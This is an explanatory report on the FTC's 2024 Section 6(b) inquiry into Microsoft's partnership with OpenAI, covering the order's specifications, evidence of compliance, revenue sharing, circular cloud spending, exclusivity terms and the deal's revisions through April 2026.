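# Microsoft's OpenAI partnership in the FTC's inquiry into AI investments

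## What did the FTC order Microsoft to hand over, and did it comply?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a United States agency that enforces antitrust law and polices unfair or deceptive business practices. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to hand over information about three artificial intelligence partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Amazon's and Google's with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. A year later, staff in the FTC's Office of Technology published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the "staff report". Microsoft appears to have answered its order, but the public cannot check how fully because the answer is confidential.

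The partnership began in July 2019, when Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI. Microsoft would supply the computing power to train OpenAI's models and get exclusive rights to much of what OpenAI built, as O'Brien reported in *Lina Khan takes on AI with FTC inquiry into Microsoft’s OpenAI partnership* (2024). The companies extended the deal in January 2023, and by the end of September 2024 Microsoft had committed $13 billion in funding. They announced a rewritten contract on 27 April 2026, so the FTC's findings describe an older version of the deal.

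Companies that build AI models need a great deal of computing power. Training a large model takes vast numbers of calculations, run in parallel on specialised chips, and generating each reply to a user, called inference, takes more. The chips need data centers, fast networks to connect them, cooling and electricity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected that to rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

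Few startups can build the computing infrastructure they need, so they rent it over the internet from a cloud provider. Microsoft rents out computing through its Azure business, and it reported $19 billion of capital spending in a single quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. At the time of the staff report, OpenAI and Anthropic had used only cloud providers for computing on the scale they needed. Lina Khan, who then chaired the FTC, said the study would help show whether such deals "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition".

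### What a Section 6(b) order compels

The FTC acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to require a company to file reports or written answers about its business, its management and its relations with other companies. The FTC does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law before it sends an order, and it can use the power for wide-ranging studies that have no "specific law enforcement purpose" (FTC, 2025).

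When the FTC investigates a possible violation, by contrast, it typically uses a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, which is similar but can also require written answers. If it then has "reason to believe" that a company is violating the law, it can bring a complaint. The FTC's separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft is this kind of inquiry and the 2024 study was not, although O'Brien and much of the press called the study an investigation.

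Information from a study can still matter to enforcers. When it announced the orders, the FTC said findings from Section 6(b) studies can inform its future actions. The U.S. Code also permits it to share confidential material with federal and state law enforcement agencies.

The FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. In the cover letter to the order, the FTC (2024) promised each company ten days' notice before disclosing anything marked "confidential", with some statutory exceptions. It also promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously. An FTC employee who discloses such material without authority commits a misdemeanor and risks up to a year in prison. These rules explain why so much of the staff report omits company names.

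The fine for ignoring an order is small. Under the U.S. Code's *Offenses and penalties*, a company that misses its deadline first gets a notice of default. If it still has not filed thirty days later, it owes $100 a day, which the FTC adjusts for inflation. The maximum was $680 a day while the five companies that received orders were preparing their answers, and the FTC raised it to $698 in January 2025. The eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) still listed $698 in July 2026. At the earlier rate, Microsoft would have owed at most about $248,000 for not filing for a full year after the grace period.

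That sum would be trivial for a company of Microsoft's size. A court order to comply is the stronger threat, because anyone who disobeys it faces a criminal fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A person who willfully makes a false statement in a required report faces up to three years in prison.

### The five specifications

The commissioners voted 3-0 to send the orders. The cover letter is dated 24 January 2024, and the FTC announced the study the next day. Each company had 45 days from receipt to respond, so if an order arrived on 24 January, the response was due by 9 March.

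FTC staff printed the full text of the demands, which the agency calls specifications, in an appendix to the staff report. The text is a template with a blank for the partner's name. With OpenAI in the blank, Microsoft had to supply the following:

1. Every agreement behind the investment or partnership, including term sheets, schedules, attachments and side letters. Microsoft also had to identify and explain each strategic reason for the deal that the company, or any officer, director or employee, had discussed or contemplated.
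2. An account of its influence over OpenAI, with documents sufficient to support it. This covered any part Microsoft played in OpenAI's decisions about launching or dropping products, about prices, about who gets access and about hiring. It also covered the subject, dates and participants of regular meetings between the companies, and any governance rights such as board seats.
3. All analyses, reports, studies and surveys that anyone had prepared by or for senior management to evaluate the deal's impact. The FTC wanted to see what executives had read about the effects on competition, on other companies, on Microsoft's own market position and on its investment plans.
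4. All senior management documents since 1 January 2022 on a list of competition topics. The list included any agreement or expectation of exclusivity with OpenAI, privileged access for either company to the other's products, and restrictions on OpenAI's freedom to set prices or terms. It also included Microsoft's willingness or ability to sell cloud computing and generative AI services to other companies.
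5. Everything Microsoft had given to any other government, in the United States or abroad, in connection with an inquiry into the same matters.

The second specification dealt with whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, which was in dispute at the time. OpenAI's board had fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and soon reinstated him, and Microsoft then received a nonvoting seat on the board. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2024 that "we definitely don't have control". The order called for material that could be used to check that claim, including the dates of meetings. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while the respondents were still sending information to the FTC.

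Under the fifth specification, the FTC could also read anything Microsoft had sent to UK and EU regulators in their own inquiries. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had invited comments on the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership in December 2023, and the European Commission said in January 2024 that it was checking whether EU merger rules covered Microsoft's investment.

FTC staff described the five specifications as "narrow" and said they had designed the orders for speed because the partnerships were changing quickly. "Narrow" is a fair description of the requests for contracts and meeting dates. It fits the fourth specification less well, which covered all senior management documents on competitive conditions for any cloud or generative AI product, even those that didn't mention OpenAI.

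### The evidence that Microsoft complied

Microsoft's filing is not public, and the FTC has not published a list of what the company sent. The most direct evidence that it complied is the staff report's statement that, after the Commission issued the orders in January 2024, "the respondents provided information through September 2024". Staff made no exception for Microsoft. They also cited respondents' internal documents throughout, including cloud providers' strategy papers and board notes, but removed the names that would show which came from Microsoft. This evidence does not show whether Microsoft answered every specification in full.

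September was about six months after the 45-day deadline, but that does not show that any company was late. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nonadjudicative Procedures* (2023), a company that receives a compulsory order must normally meet FTC staff within 14 days to discuss how it will comply. Certain senior officials can then change the terms in writing and extend the deadline for a company that has made "satisfactory progress toward compliance". The FTC has confirmed that this power covers Section 6(b) orders. The cover letter also invited companies to send any further information they thought relevant, so a respondent could have met its deadline and supplied more material afterwards. September is also the end date for the five respondents as a group, so Microsoft may have finished well before then.

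There is also no sign that Microsoft fought the order. A company that objects can petition the FTC to limit or quash (cancel) it. Under the agency's rules, as reproduced by LegalFix, these petitions and the FTC's rulings on them are public, except for any confidential parts. No petition from Microsoft has come to light. One may still exist, but a public challenge by one of the world's largest companies would have been hard to miss.

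Litigation records offer a little more evidence of the same kind. The FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2024) lists the agency's cases as of 31 December 2024. Its section on enforcing subpoenas and civil investigative demands has two entries, Match Group and MGM Resorts, but a suit over an unanswered Section 6(b) order might appear under civil penalties instead. The list of suits against the agency has no case in Microsoft's name, though companies do sometimes sue over these studies. Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, sued the FTC in September 2024 over a Section 6(b) study of its industry, alleging bias and due process violations. An *FTC v. Microsoft* entry elsewhere in the report concerns Microsoft's purchase of the game company Activision Blizzard, not OpenAI.

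The evidence suggests that Microsoft complied in the ordinary way, probably on a timetable its lawyers worked out with FTC staff. That evidence consists of one general sentence and the absence of any visible dispute.

### How to read the staff report

The FTC (2025) released the staff report on 17 January 2025. It draws on the respondents' documents up to September 2024 and on public information up to January 2025. On the title page, staff state that the views are their own and not necessarily the Commission's, and that they made no judgment about whether any company, including Microsoft, had broken the law. They added that they had not carried out a formal legal or economic analysis.

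To learn what Microsoft did, a reader must also work out when FTC staff are writing about Microsoft. The staff's statements come in three kinds.

Some of the staff's statements name the companies and rely on public sources. For example, staff wrote that Microsoft had built a supercomputer "in collaboration with and exclusively for OpenAI", quoting Microsoft's own published material. Anyone can check a statement like this, and it is safe to repeat about Microsoft, but it may add little to what was known before the study.

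Others are anonymised findings, which staff drew from private documents and attributed only to "at least one" company or partnership. According to the FTC, at least one cloud provider saw its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn how to develop the most advanced models and become a significant player itself. That description could fit Microsoft, Amazon or Google, since all three were developing their own models. Microsoft's partnership was the largest of the three, but that doesn't show it was the provider described.

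The remaining statements are redacted, with the company's name and some of the substance removed. In one passage, staff described notes from an unnamed cloud provider's internal board meeting about early access to hardware innovations through its partnership. The quotation from those notes is redacted, leaving only the staff's conclusion that the provider had obtained "hardware-related business intelligence".

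The footnotes are the quickest way to tell public sources from private ones. A public source has a title and usually a web address, while a private one appears only as "Respondent Document Submission", often followed by a gap. The headings are less reliable because many begin "The partnerships provide", which suggests that every term applies to all three deals. According to a footnote near the start, some may not.

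A statement about "at least one" cloud provider may not refer to Microsoft, and one about "multiple partnerships" could refer only to the two Anthropic deals. A statement that doesn't name Microsoft is certain to include it only if it covers all three cloud providers, such as the observation that each develops its own generative AI products.

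## What did the report find about equity, revenue sharing and compute spending?

FTC staff found that the cloud providers could make money from the AI developers they backed by holding stakes in them, taking a share of their sales and charging them for computing. Everything staff published about Microsoft by name on these subjects came from press reports and the companies' public statements. The respondents' private documents supported the general pattern, but staff did not attribute any financial details in them to Microsoft. Microsoft and OpenAI have since disclosed more financial details than the staff report did and have changed most of the terms.

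### Microsoft's investment and the profit cap

FTC staff put Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion. That includes the $13 billion Microsoft had committed by September 2024 and another $750 million that, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, Microsoft invested that October.

Microsoft had paid $11.7 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the end of 2025, according to Game Industry Library's (2026) summary of a later filing. The $13.75 billion is therefore better read as the size of the deal than as the cash OpenAI had received when FTC staff wrote the report.

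Staff also collected public figures for what each AI developer had promised to spend on its investor's cloud:

| | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic | Google–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Reported cloud spending commitment | "Billions" | At least $4 billion, before any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

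FTC staff knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI, whereas Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Staff reported, citing OpenAI's website and *Fortune*, that OpenAI capped the profit it would allocate to Microsoft at $92 billion. If they learned more from the contracts Microsoft had to supply, they did not publish it.

A capped right to profits pays its holder a portion of a company's profits until the payments reach the cap. A shareholder instead owns a fraction of the company, and the value of that fraction has no upper limit.

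A capped right to a company's profits can be worth about as much as equity if the company does modestly well, but much less if it does very well. Suppose one investor owns half of a company's shares and another has a right to half of its profits, up to a total of $100 million. If the company earns $150 million over its life and pays it all out, each investor receives $75 million. If it earns and pays out $1 billion, the shareholder receives $500 million and the other investor receives $100 million. Microsoft's reported cap was about seven times its $13 billion commitment, which would be an excellent return for most investors but a limited one if OpenAI became one of the world's most valuable companies.

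### The possibility of a takeover

In their summary, FTC staff wrote that the partnerships "leave open the possibility that the AI developers could be fully acquired" by the cloud providers. Their evidence for this is weaker than the summary implies. They reported that at least some respondents recognised in their documents that a cloud provider might acquire its partner. Staff quoted one respondent's internal comments about this, but redacted the quotation.

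Other documents indicated that some respondents, which staff did not identify, were less receptive to the idea. They could have been AI developers that wanted to stay independent or investors that didn't want to buy. Staff added that both sides had considered extending their partnerships with further funding.

The report anonymises all of this, so it does not show that Microsoft planned to buy OpenAI or that OpenAI resisted. Recognising that an acquisition is possible is also very different from proposing one, and any large investor's advisers would probably consider the possibility.

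### Revenue sharing in both directions

A revenue share is a contractual percentage of one partner's sales, paid to the other. Unlike a share of profits, it is due even when the company paying it loses money. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports $4.8 billion of net losses on its OpenAI investments in the year to June 2025, mostly because Microsoft's accounts include a portion of OpenAI's results. Microsoft's right to a share of OpenAI's profits could not pay much while OpenAI was losing money, but a revenue share could.

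FTC staff cited press reports that all three partnerships had revenue-sharing agreements. The reported payments included a portion of what the AI developers earned through their own APIs, the interfaces that let other companies' software use a model. Staff wrote that internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in "multiple partnerships", but they redacted the details, published no percentages and did not name the partnerships.

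In October 2025 the companies confirmed that Microsoft's deal included revenue sharing when they announced that their "revenue share agreement" would continue. In April 2026 they announced that Microsoft would "no longer pay a revenue share to OpenAI", which showed that Microsoft had been paying OpenAI as well as receiving a share of its revenue. FTC staff had described revenue sharing only as income for cloud providers.

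The revenue-sharing percentages come from press reports. Where's Your Ed At's *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference* quotes The Verge as reporting that Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's revenue from ChatGPT and its API. Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models directly to businesses through its Azure OpenAI service. TechCrunch reported a similar payment on revenue from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

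Because each company shared revenue with the other, a single figure for "the revenue share" can mislead. Suppose OpenAI sells $10 billion of its products in a year and Microsoft sells $4 billion of services built on OpenAI's models. At 20% each way, OpenAI owes Microsoft $2 billion and Microsoft owes OpenAI $800 million, so Microsoft receives a net $1.2 billion.

Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, reported from leaked documents that OpenAI paid Microsoft $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.9 million in the first three quarters of 2025. Neither company had confirmed those figures when The Decoder covered them. According to TechCrunch, they were net payments, after Microsoft had subtracted what it owed OpenAI. If so, dividing them by 20% would underestimate OpenAI's sales.

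OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft were separate from its cloud bills. Microsoft charged OpenAI for the computing needed to run its models and also took a percentage of what OpenAI earned by selling access to them.

### Circular spending

According to the FTC, the partnerships required AI developers to spend "a large portion" of the investment they received on the investor's cloud services. They could use the money to train models, answer users' requests or store data. Staff called this circular spending and wrote that, to a significant extent, the cloud provider was investing by supplying computing.

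Staff publicly described OpenAI's commitment only as "Billions", a word taken from a November 2023 *Wall Street Journal* article. They had access to the contracts but did not publish the amount. They noted that OpenAI had publicly named Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider, so its spending on rented computing would go to Azure while that arrangement lasted.

In a hypothetical example, a cloud provider invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion on the provider's cloud. Supplying those services costs the provider $5 billion. The provider has paid out $15 billion and received $8 billion, so its net cash outlay is $7 billion, and it still owns the whole stake it bought for $10 billion.

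The developer has $8 billion of computing and $2 billion in cash for salaries and everything else, and it may be satisfied with that split. One cloud provider, which staff did not name, wrote in an internal document that the quality of AI models was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources" available. Another document indicated that at least one respondent, also unnamed, expected only a small number of companies to be able to scale past the best existing models.

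In the example, the provider saves $3 billion compared with an outside investor who puts in the same $10 billion. That saving is its profit on the computing services, so it depends on their price. If the services cost $8 billion to supply, the provider's net cost would be the full $10 billion.

The saving also depends on whether the provider could have sold the computing to someone else. If other customers would have paid the same $8 billion, the provider would have earned its $3 billion profit without investing in the developer. Staff cited a 2023 press report that some AI developers were waiting months for servers with AI chips, so this was a realistic possibility. Circular spending helps the investor most when it brings in business that would otherwise have gone to a competitor or not existed.

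Staff wrote that circular spending was one way cloud providers "may potentially aim" to reduce the amount they stood to lose. One unnamed provider wrote in its documents that it considered the downside limited because, if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the infrastructure it built for the partner or use it internally.

### Whether investment and cloud spending were linked

At least one cloud provider, which staff did not name in the text, had claimed publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate because different teams had negotiated them. Staff contrasted this claim with private documents and wrote that the documents suggested multiple respondents may see investments as linked to cloud spending. One cloud provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the opportunity to win a large cloud commitment.

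The list is good evidence that this provider had cloud sales in mind when it considered the partnership. It does not prove that the public claim was false, because separate teams can negotiate two contracts while executives approve both as a package, and the list may have come from a different company than the claim. It also does not show how Microsoft saw its own deal.

For Microsoft, the public terms are more useful than the anonymised documents. Under a partnership announced in 2019, Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider, so it could expect to receive much of what OpenAI spent on computing.

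### Discounts on computing

Staff found that some cloud providers gave their AI partners discounts "significantly larger" than certain publicly advertised ones. Staff did not publish any rates or identify the partnerships.

The report gives two public examples for comparison, neither involving Azure. Google advertised discounts of about 56% over three years on certain AI servers in the United States. An industry guide suggested that a customer promising to spend $1 million a year with Amazon's cloud business could reasonably expect a 6% discount. The gap between these examples makes the finding hard to interpret, because a discount much larger than 6% might be routine for a customer spending billions, but one much larger than 56% would be extraordinary.

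Large customers also rarely pay the advertised price, because cloud providers negotiate discounts privately. The study did not cover discounts offered outside the partnerships, so staff could not compare them with the AI developers' terms. The finding shows that at least some AI developers got better prices than some advertised offers, but not that they got better prices than other customers of the same size.

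FTC staff cited the supercomputer Microsoft built for OpenAI as an example of help that went beyond funding and discounts. Microsoft had ranked it among the top five publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

### The October 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced a new agreement that resolved the question staff had raised about ownership. OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Microsoft (2025) put its holding in the new corporation at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. That percentage is "as-converted diluted", meaning it counts the shares that would exist if everyone with a right to receive shares had received them. Microsoft's stake was 32.5% before OpenAI's then-recent funding rounds brought in other investors.

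The announcement did not mention a profit cap. It valued Microsoft's stake at $135 billion, already more than the $92 billion that Microsoft could reportedly have collected under the old arrangement and about ten times what it had committed to OpenAI. Microsoft has not received the $135 billion as money. For the year to June 2026, it recorded a net gain of $6.5 billion on its OpenAI investments, mainly because of the restructuring.

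OpenAI also agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI (2025) published the same terms, and neither company said over what period OpenAI would spend the money. In the same agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, which had let it claim new work before OpenAI took it elsewhere.

The term "circular spending" fits OpenAI's $250 billion commitment less well than it fit the earlier deal. That amount is about 19 times Microsoft's $13 billion funding commitment, so OpenAI will have to get most of the money from customers, lenders or other investors. Microsoft still benefits as both a shareholder and a supplier, but it is no longer mainly getting its own money back.

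### What OpenAI pays under the April 2026 agreement

Under the October 2025 agreement, the revenue share would last until an independent panel verified that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that matches or exceeds human intelligence. The April 2026 agreement removed that condition. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep paying through 2030, whatever its technical progress, "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap". Microsoft stopped its own payments to OpenAI. The agreement also ended Microsoft's exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and allowed OpenAI to sell its products on any cloud.

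Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI (2026) published the rate or the cap in these announcements. The rate is 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). The cap is $38 billion, according to a person with knowledge of the deal cited by The Information, whose report Reuters relayed in *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026).

If both figures are right, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of sales, and the cap would save it nothing before then. The Information reported that without a cap, the payments could have come to as much as $135 billion through 2030 if OpenAI met its long-term revenue goals, so the new deal could save it $97 billion. That saving depends on sales of about $675 billion. Microsoft's stake was also valued at $135 billion, but the two figures are unrelated.

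OpenAI had apparently hoped to pay Microsoft a smaller percentage of its revenue. While the companies were still negotiating, Muppidi, Holmes and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners* that OpenAI had told some shareholders the percentage would fall considerably. In April, it instead got a limit on the total it would pay.

The effect on Microsoft depends on how fast OpenAI grows. In the earlier example, where OpenAI sells $10 billion and Microsoft sells $4 billion, Microsoft's net income from revenue sharing rises from $1.2 billion a year to $2 billion because it no longer pays anything back. Microsoft is worse off only if OpenAI's sales grow so much that the cap costs Microsoft more than it saves on its own payments.

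Neither company mentioned the $250 billion Azure commitment when announcing the April agreement, though they described Microsoft as OpenAI's "primary cloud partner". OpenAI is still a very large customer. Prior (2026) reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft's revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. That is nearly twice Microsoft's entire funding commitment. According to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, the revenue was $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox.

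These figures are revenue, and Microsoft has not published its profit margin on the business. Outsiders still cannot work through the circular spending example with real numbers because they don't know what it costs Microsoft to supply OpenAI's computing.

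## What did the report find about exclusivity, influence and access to technology?

FTC staff were more specific about Microsoft on control than on money. They reported by name that Azure was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, that Microsoft had built a supercomputer only OpenAI could use, and that Microsoft had held a seat at OpenAI's board meetings. All of this was already public. The new findings mostly concerned information that AI developers passed to the cloud providers backing them, and staff published those findings without naming the companies. Microsoft and OpenAI have since ended most of the exclusivity.

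### Exclusivity in both directions

OpenAI announced in July 2019 that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2023 Microsoft announced that Azure would power all of OpenAI's work, including its research, products and API. The FTC cited both announcements as evidence that the exclusivity dated from the start of the partnership. OpenAI's 2019 announcement supports the FTC's date over the one in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), which is four years later.

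Microsoft also made commitments. In May 2020 it announced a supercomputer it had built specifically to train OpenAI's models. It later described the machine as the largest built in the public cloud up to that time. Staff wrote that OpenAI had sole use of it "at least during the period of exclusivity", but did not say when that period would end. Their sources dated from 2020 and 2023, so it is unclear whether Microsoft was still reserving the machine for OpenAI in January 2025. By then it was almost five years old and probably supplied only a small part of OpenAI's computing.

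The earlier contract also seems to have restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently, which staff did not mention. When Microsoft announced the October 2025 agreement, it wrote that it "can now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies, and the word "now" implies an earlier restriction.

### Parity terms

A parity term is less restrictive than exclusivity. It lets the AI developer sell its models elsewhere, but not offer a better or earlier model outside its partner's cloud. Staff found that at least one partnership, which they did not name, effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud equivalent to those on its own API.

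If a developer finishes a model in March but its partner's cloud can't offer it until May, a parity term makes the developer wait until May to sell the model through its own API. Without the term, the developer could use those two months to win over customers who want the newest version. The term also prevents the developer from reserving a substantially stronger model for customers who buy from it directly.

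Cloud providers have reason to want this protection because they and their partners often sell the same models to the same businesses. For example, a company that wanted to use OpenAI's models could buy access from OpenAI or from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

One unnamed cloud provider listed the ways it had sought parity with another party, whose identity is redacted. Its "core ask" was to get models and updates at the same time. It also wanted equal features, pricing and marketing, and comparable pay for the developer's salespeople when they sold through its cloud. The list could describe any of the three partnerships. Anthropic had two cloud partners, each with a reason to want terms as good as the other's. No rival cloud sold OpenAI's API, but Microsoft competed with OpenAI's own sales and could have wanted to match its terms.

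### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board. The company could attend board meetings and see confidential information but could not vote on choosing directors, according to Robson (2024) in *Microsoft gives up OpenAI observer seat amid regulator scrutiny*.

Microsoft resigned its non-voting seat on OpenAI's board in a letter dated 9 July 2024, "effective immediately". Microsoft said OpenAI no longer needed its participation because governance had improved since the previous year's turmoil, as Chan (2024) reported in *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies*. The press, including a Reuters article that FTC staff cited, linked the decision to antitrust scrutiny. Both explanations could be true. The seat gave Microsoft little formal power, but it was an obvious thing for regulators to ask about.

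After giving up its seat in the boardroom, Microsoft could no longer hear directors argue before they decided, but it still had a way to find out how OpenAI was doing. Staff cited a company spokesperson as saying that Microsoft would continue to receive information from OpenAI and that there would be regular meetings for stakeholders.

Microsoft and OpenAI had earlier shared a voting director. Staff wrote that this person had served on both boards for over three years. They did not name him in the text, but their footnote cites a CNBC article about Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, leaving OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts of interest. Staff did not say that Hoffman represented Microsoft at OpenAI or that he had influenced any particular decision. He left more than eight months before OpenAI's board fired Altman.

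Staff did not name the companies in the remaining findings on influence. At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the AI developer. Documents showed that one provider had a right to give input on a redacted subject, and that at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Staff thought these rights might let providers influence their partners. They added that providers had used the rights to differing extents, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations.

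A right to be consulted does not give a company the power to decide, but its advice may be hard to ignore when it supplies both the money and the computing. The FTC had asked Microsoft about its part in OpenAI's decisions, but staff published no answer under Microsoft's name. The report therefore neither confirms nor refutes Nadella's statement that Microsoft did not have control.

### Access to OpenAI's technology

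In an interview published on 21 November 2023, during the crisis over Altman's firing, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft also had the people, the computing and the data. Staff quoted the remark when discussing cloud providers' access to their partners' technology.

Nadella spoke when Microsoft's customers needed reassurance, so he had good reason to sound confident. His claim about rights is easier to check than his claim that Microsoft could have continued the work alone. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) said its rights covered OpenAI's models and infrastructure, for use in products such as its Copilot assistant.

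The October 2025 agreement shows how far those rights went. It divided OpenAI's intellectual property into two parts:

- Research IP is the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and systems. It includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. Microsoft's rights to it would last through 2030, or until an expert panel verified AGI if that came sooner.
- Everything else includes the models' architecture and weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs), the code for running and fine-tuning them, and data center technology. Microsoft kept its rights to these as well, and its rights to models and products now ran through 2032. OpenAI's consumer hardware was excluded.

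FTC staff had written, without naming the companies, that multiple partnerships gave cloud providers access to core technologies, in some cases with rights to test or sell them. Staff had also found documents describing access to model specifications and development methods. Microsoft's announcement shows that its contract covered both finished models and the methods behind them, but not how much of that material its engineers received or used.

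The companies also worked together on chips. Microsoft designs an AI chip called Maia, which customers can use only through Azure. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI had helped Microsoft refine the chip and test it with OpenAI's models. This gave Microsoft feedback from a company running some of the world's largest models, and OpenAI could expect hardware better suited to its needs.

Staff found other advantages to this kind of work but did not identify the companies. A participant in at least one partnership estimated that designing chips together had improved performance for the price. At least one provider saw its partnership as a way to keep a major AI developer from training its models solely on a competitor's chips.

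### What cloud providers learned from their partners

The report found that at least one partnership provided for the companies to exchange employees, who could join teams at the other company, develop products there and spend most of their time on its work. One respondent called embedded employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology and intellectual property. A cloud provider with a contractual right to a model's code may also learn from embedded employees why the developers built it that way and what they tried first.

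In return, the developers' staff met regularly with cloud engineers to fix problems that were blocking their work. Ordinary customers might have to pay extra for this level of support.

Cloud providers also saw their partners' business figures. At least one had access to customer counts for its partner's own API and viewed weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. A respondent described AI developers' financial information as "very sensitive".

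Some of this sharing is unsurprising, since an investor normally sees a company's accounts and a partner that receives a share of sales needs sales figures to check its payments. Weekly trends and customer counts are more revealing because they can show which products are becoming popular early enough to copy them. One provider also valued what it learned about computing needs, calling its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning AI infrastructure.

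Staff reported that at least one provider had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, which may be cheaper than paying people to write them. The provider wrote internally that the data could speed up its development and help it judge the value of high-quality training data. Another provider was interested in getting its partner's data directly.

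At least one AI developer sought, or planned to seek, training data from its cloud partner's products. Cloud providers hold large amounts of text, images and video that a developer could not collect from the public web.

The providers' internal documents suggest that they had different plans for this knowledge. Executives at one provider agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner. Another worried that it would miss the chance to develop important technology if it waited for its own models to mature, and expected to learn faster by working with its partner. One respondent described a risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research.

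Each of these passages may or may not be about Microsoft. Its licence and the Maia project make it plausible that Microsoft received detailed technical information, but they are not evidence that it saw weekly revenue figures or planned to train on OpenAI's outputs.

### How the exclusivity ended

The companies loosened their arrangement in three steps, starting four days after the FTC released the staff report.

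| | Who could supply OpenAI's computing | Where OpenAI's API could run | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft | Azure | Exclusive |
| From January 2025 | Others, if Microsoft declined new work | Azure | Exclusive |
| From October 2025 | Anyone | Azure until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | Exclusive until AGI |
| From April 2026 | Anyone, with Microsoft as "primary cloud partner" | Any cloud | Non-exclusive through 2032 |

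On 21 January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use another provider if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build more capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that the change allowed OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure project announced the same day.

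Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025 but kept its exclusivity over the API. OpenAI could now develop some products jointly with other companies. Those offered through an API had to stay on Azure, while the others could run on any cloud.

That restriction became more awkward as OpenAI grew closer to Amazon, a direct rival to Azure. OpenAI announced a major partnership with Amazon's cloud business in February 2026, as Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports. Amazon also put $50 billion into OpenAI's $110 billion funding round that month. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) notes that OpenAI also had a deal with Google's cloud business.

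Under an April 2026 agreement, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). The exclusivity had been due to end if OpenAI achieved AGI, but the companies ended it without waiting for a decision on whether that had happened.

Microsoft kept one advantage over other cloud providers. OpenAI has to launch its products on Azure first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need, as Microsoft put it in April. Taken literally, this means OpenAI can launch elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support those features. Foley read the exception as applying if Microsoft is either unable or unwilling. Under the literal reading, Microsoft might be able to hold up the launch of a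 product that it could support but would rather not. The companies have not published the contract or said how long Azure's head start lasts.

This term resembles the parity requirement that staff described without naming the companies involved. Both prevent a developer from launching a model elsewhere before its partner's cloud has it. The resemblance does not show that Microsoft had a parity term in 2024.

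### Which descriptions are out of date

FTC staff described Microsoft as OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider," which is no longer accurate. For new capacity, it stopped being accurate within a week of the report's publication. Staff also described the observer seat as one Microsoft used to have, which is still correct.

Nadella's claim that Microsoft has the rights to continue OpenAI's work is still partly true. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now license the same technology to Microsoft's competitors. The April announcement does not mention research IP, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still has the access to OpenAI's development methods that it negotiated in October. The two companies are still working together on chips.

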